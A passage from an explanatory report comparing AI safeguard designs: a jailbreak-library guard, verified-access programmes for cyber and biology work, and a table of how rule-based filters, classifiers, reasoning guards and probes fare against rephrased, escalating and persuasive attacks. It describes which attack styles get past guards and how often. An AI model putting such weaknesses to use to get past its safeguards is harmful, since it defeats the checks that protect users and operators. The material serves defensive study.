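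*GuardrailAgent* updates faster because it adds examples to a library instead of retraining a model. The detection rate of its request checks rose from 3.3% with an empty library to 80.0% after about 90 jailbreaks. Detection improved quickly for attacks built on a fixed template, but was much worse for attacks that another language model had refined one by one. In this mode, the system learns only from jailbreaks that its answer check catches, so it can't learn from attacks that get past both the request and answer checks.

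Automatic updates can also add false alarms. In one case, the system matched a harmless request for a one-day itinerary in Rome with an entry from a public jailbreak collection. The entry was a request for a travel itinerary too, and nothing in the published extract looks like an attack. A person checking new entries might have removed it, but the check would have slowed the update.

### Checking who is asking

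Anthropic says that whether high-risk security work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorization. Verified access checks the user's identity or profession beforehand, so part of this doesn't have to be determined in the conversation.

In the earlier refund example, the guard couldn't tell 90 true claims of a manager's approval from 10 false ones. If code instead looks up each order's approval in a record that only managers can edit, it can pay the 90 approved refunds and refuse the other 10.

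OpenAI applies this idea in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives security professionals abilities it withholds from ordinary accounts. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme began in February with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people who provide more evidence that they are defenders.

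Individual members have to pass a government ID check. Since September 1, 2026, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. Members without one return to standard access. Without the passkey requirement, a thief with a stolen password could take over the account of someone who had passed the ID check and use their access.

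Organizations apply through a form, and OpenAI makes their answers and assurances part of the contract. A false assurance could have legal consequences, unlike a false claim typed into a chat, though signing an assurance doesn't prove it is true.

In biology, the checks have developed more slowly than the models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says biology and chemistry researchers would remain limited to its Opus-class models while the company worked with the US government on access to stronger ones. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

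Verification lets an operator use a narrower safety margin for a group that probably contains fewer attackers. The chemist in the suspension example could then work with fewer false alarms, while unverified users would still face the stricter guard. To be verified, users have to give up some privacy by handing over identity documents, and then wait for approval. Students, independent researchers and people without the right documents or employer may not qualify.

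A verified security tester can still attack a company that never hired them. To rule that out, the operator would have to check the authorization for each job, for example with the owner of the system being tested.

### How the designs compare

The table compares five designs using the evidence in this and earlier sections. "Plain classifiers" are guard models that judge text without writing out their reasoning. "By design" marks a conclusion that follows from how a safeguard works, not from a measurement. The percentages come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

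There is especially little evidence on persuasion. McKenzie and colleagues found that ordinary attacks, including persuasive rewriting, got past every published guard model they tested. Two general models prompted as judges stopped all the persuasive rewrites of one set of clearly harmful requests, at a setting where they also refused 15% of harmless requests. The rewrites changed the wording of the requests as well as adding arguments, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion.

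| | Text rules | Action rules | Plain classifiers | Reasoning guard models | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rephrasing** | Weak: 69–99% of forbidden-command lists had gaps | Unaffected if the rule checks the action itself (by design) | Three guards caught 15–54% of indirect requests | One guard caught 59% of indirect requests | Two probes caught 21–22% of a harder set of indirect requests |
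| **Escalation** | Weak: each message can use ordinary words (by design) | Strong only if the rule keeps the right running total (by design) | 56–70% of human-written attacks succeeded | Untested | Untested on their own |
| **Persuasion** | Unaffected (by design) | Unaffected unless the assistant supplies the facts (by design) | Persuasive rewriting often worked; arguments alone untested | Untested | Untested |
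| **False alarms** | Block harmless uses of listed words (by design) | Task completion fell from 67% to 63% with Progent and to 26% with CaMeL | From 0.04% of Anthropic's traffic to 99% of harmless prompts with disguised words | 0.4% of harmless actions in Claude Code, after a first-stage screen | More false alarms on science questions than a text classifier |
| **Cost** | Almost none | Low for simple limits (by design); tasks took 13 times as long with CaMeL | 23.7% more computation in Anthropic's 2025 system | Slow, according to OpenAI | Almost none |
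| **Ease of audit** | Easy: the operator can see what matched | Rules are readable, but programmers can overlook gaps | Hard: a label or score without reasons (by design) | Easier: the operator can read the written reasoning | Hard: a score without reasons (by design) |
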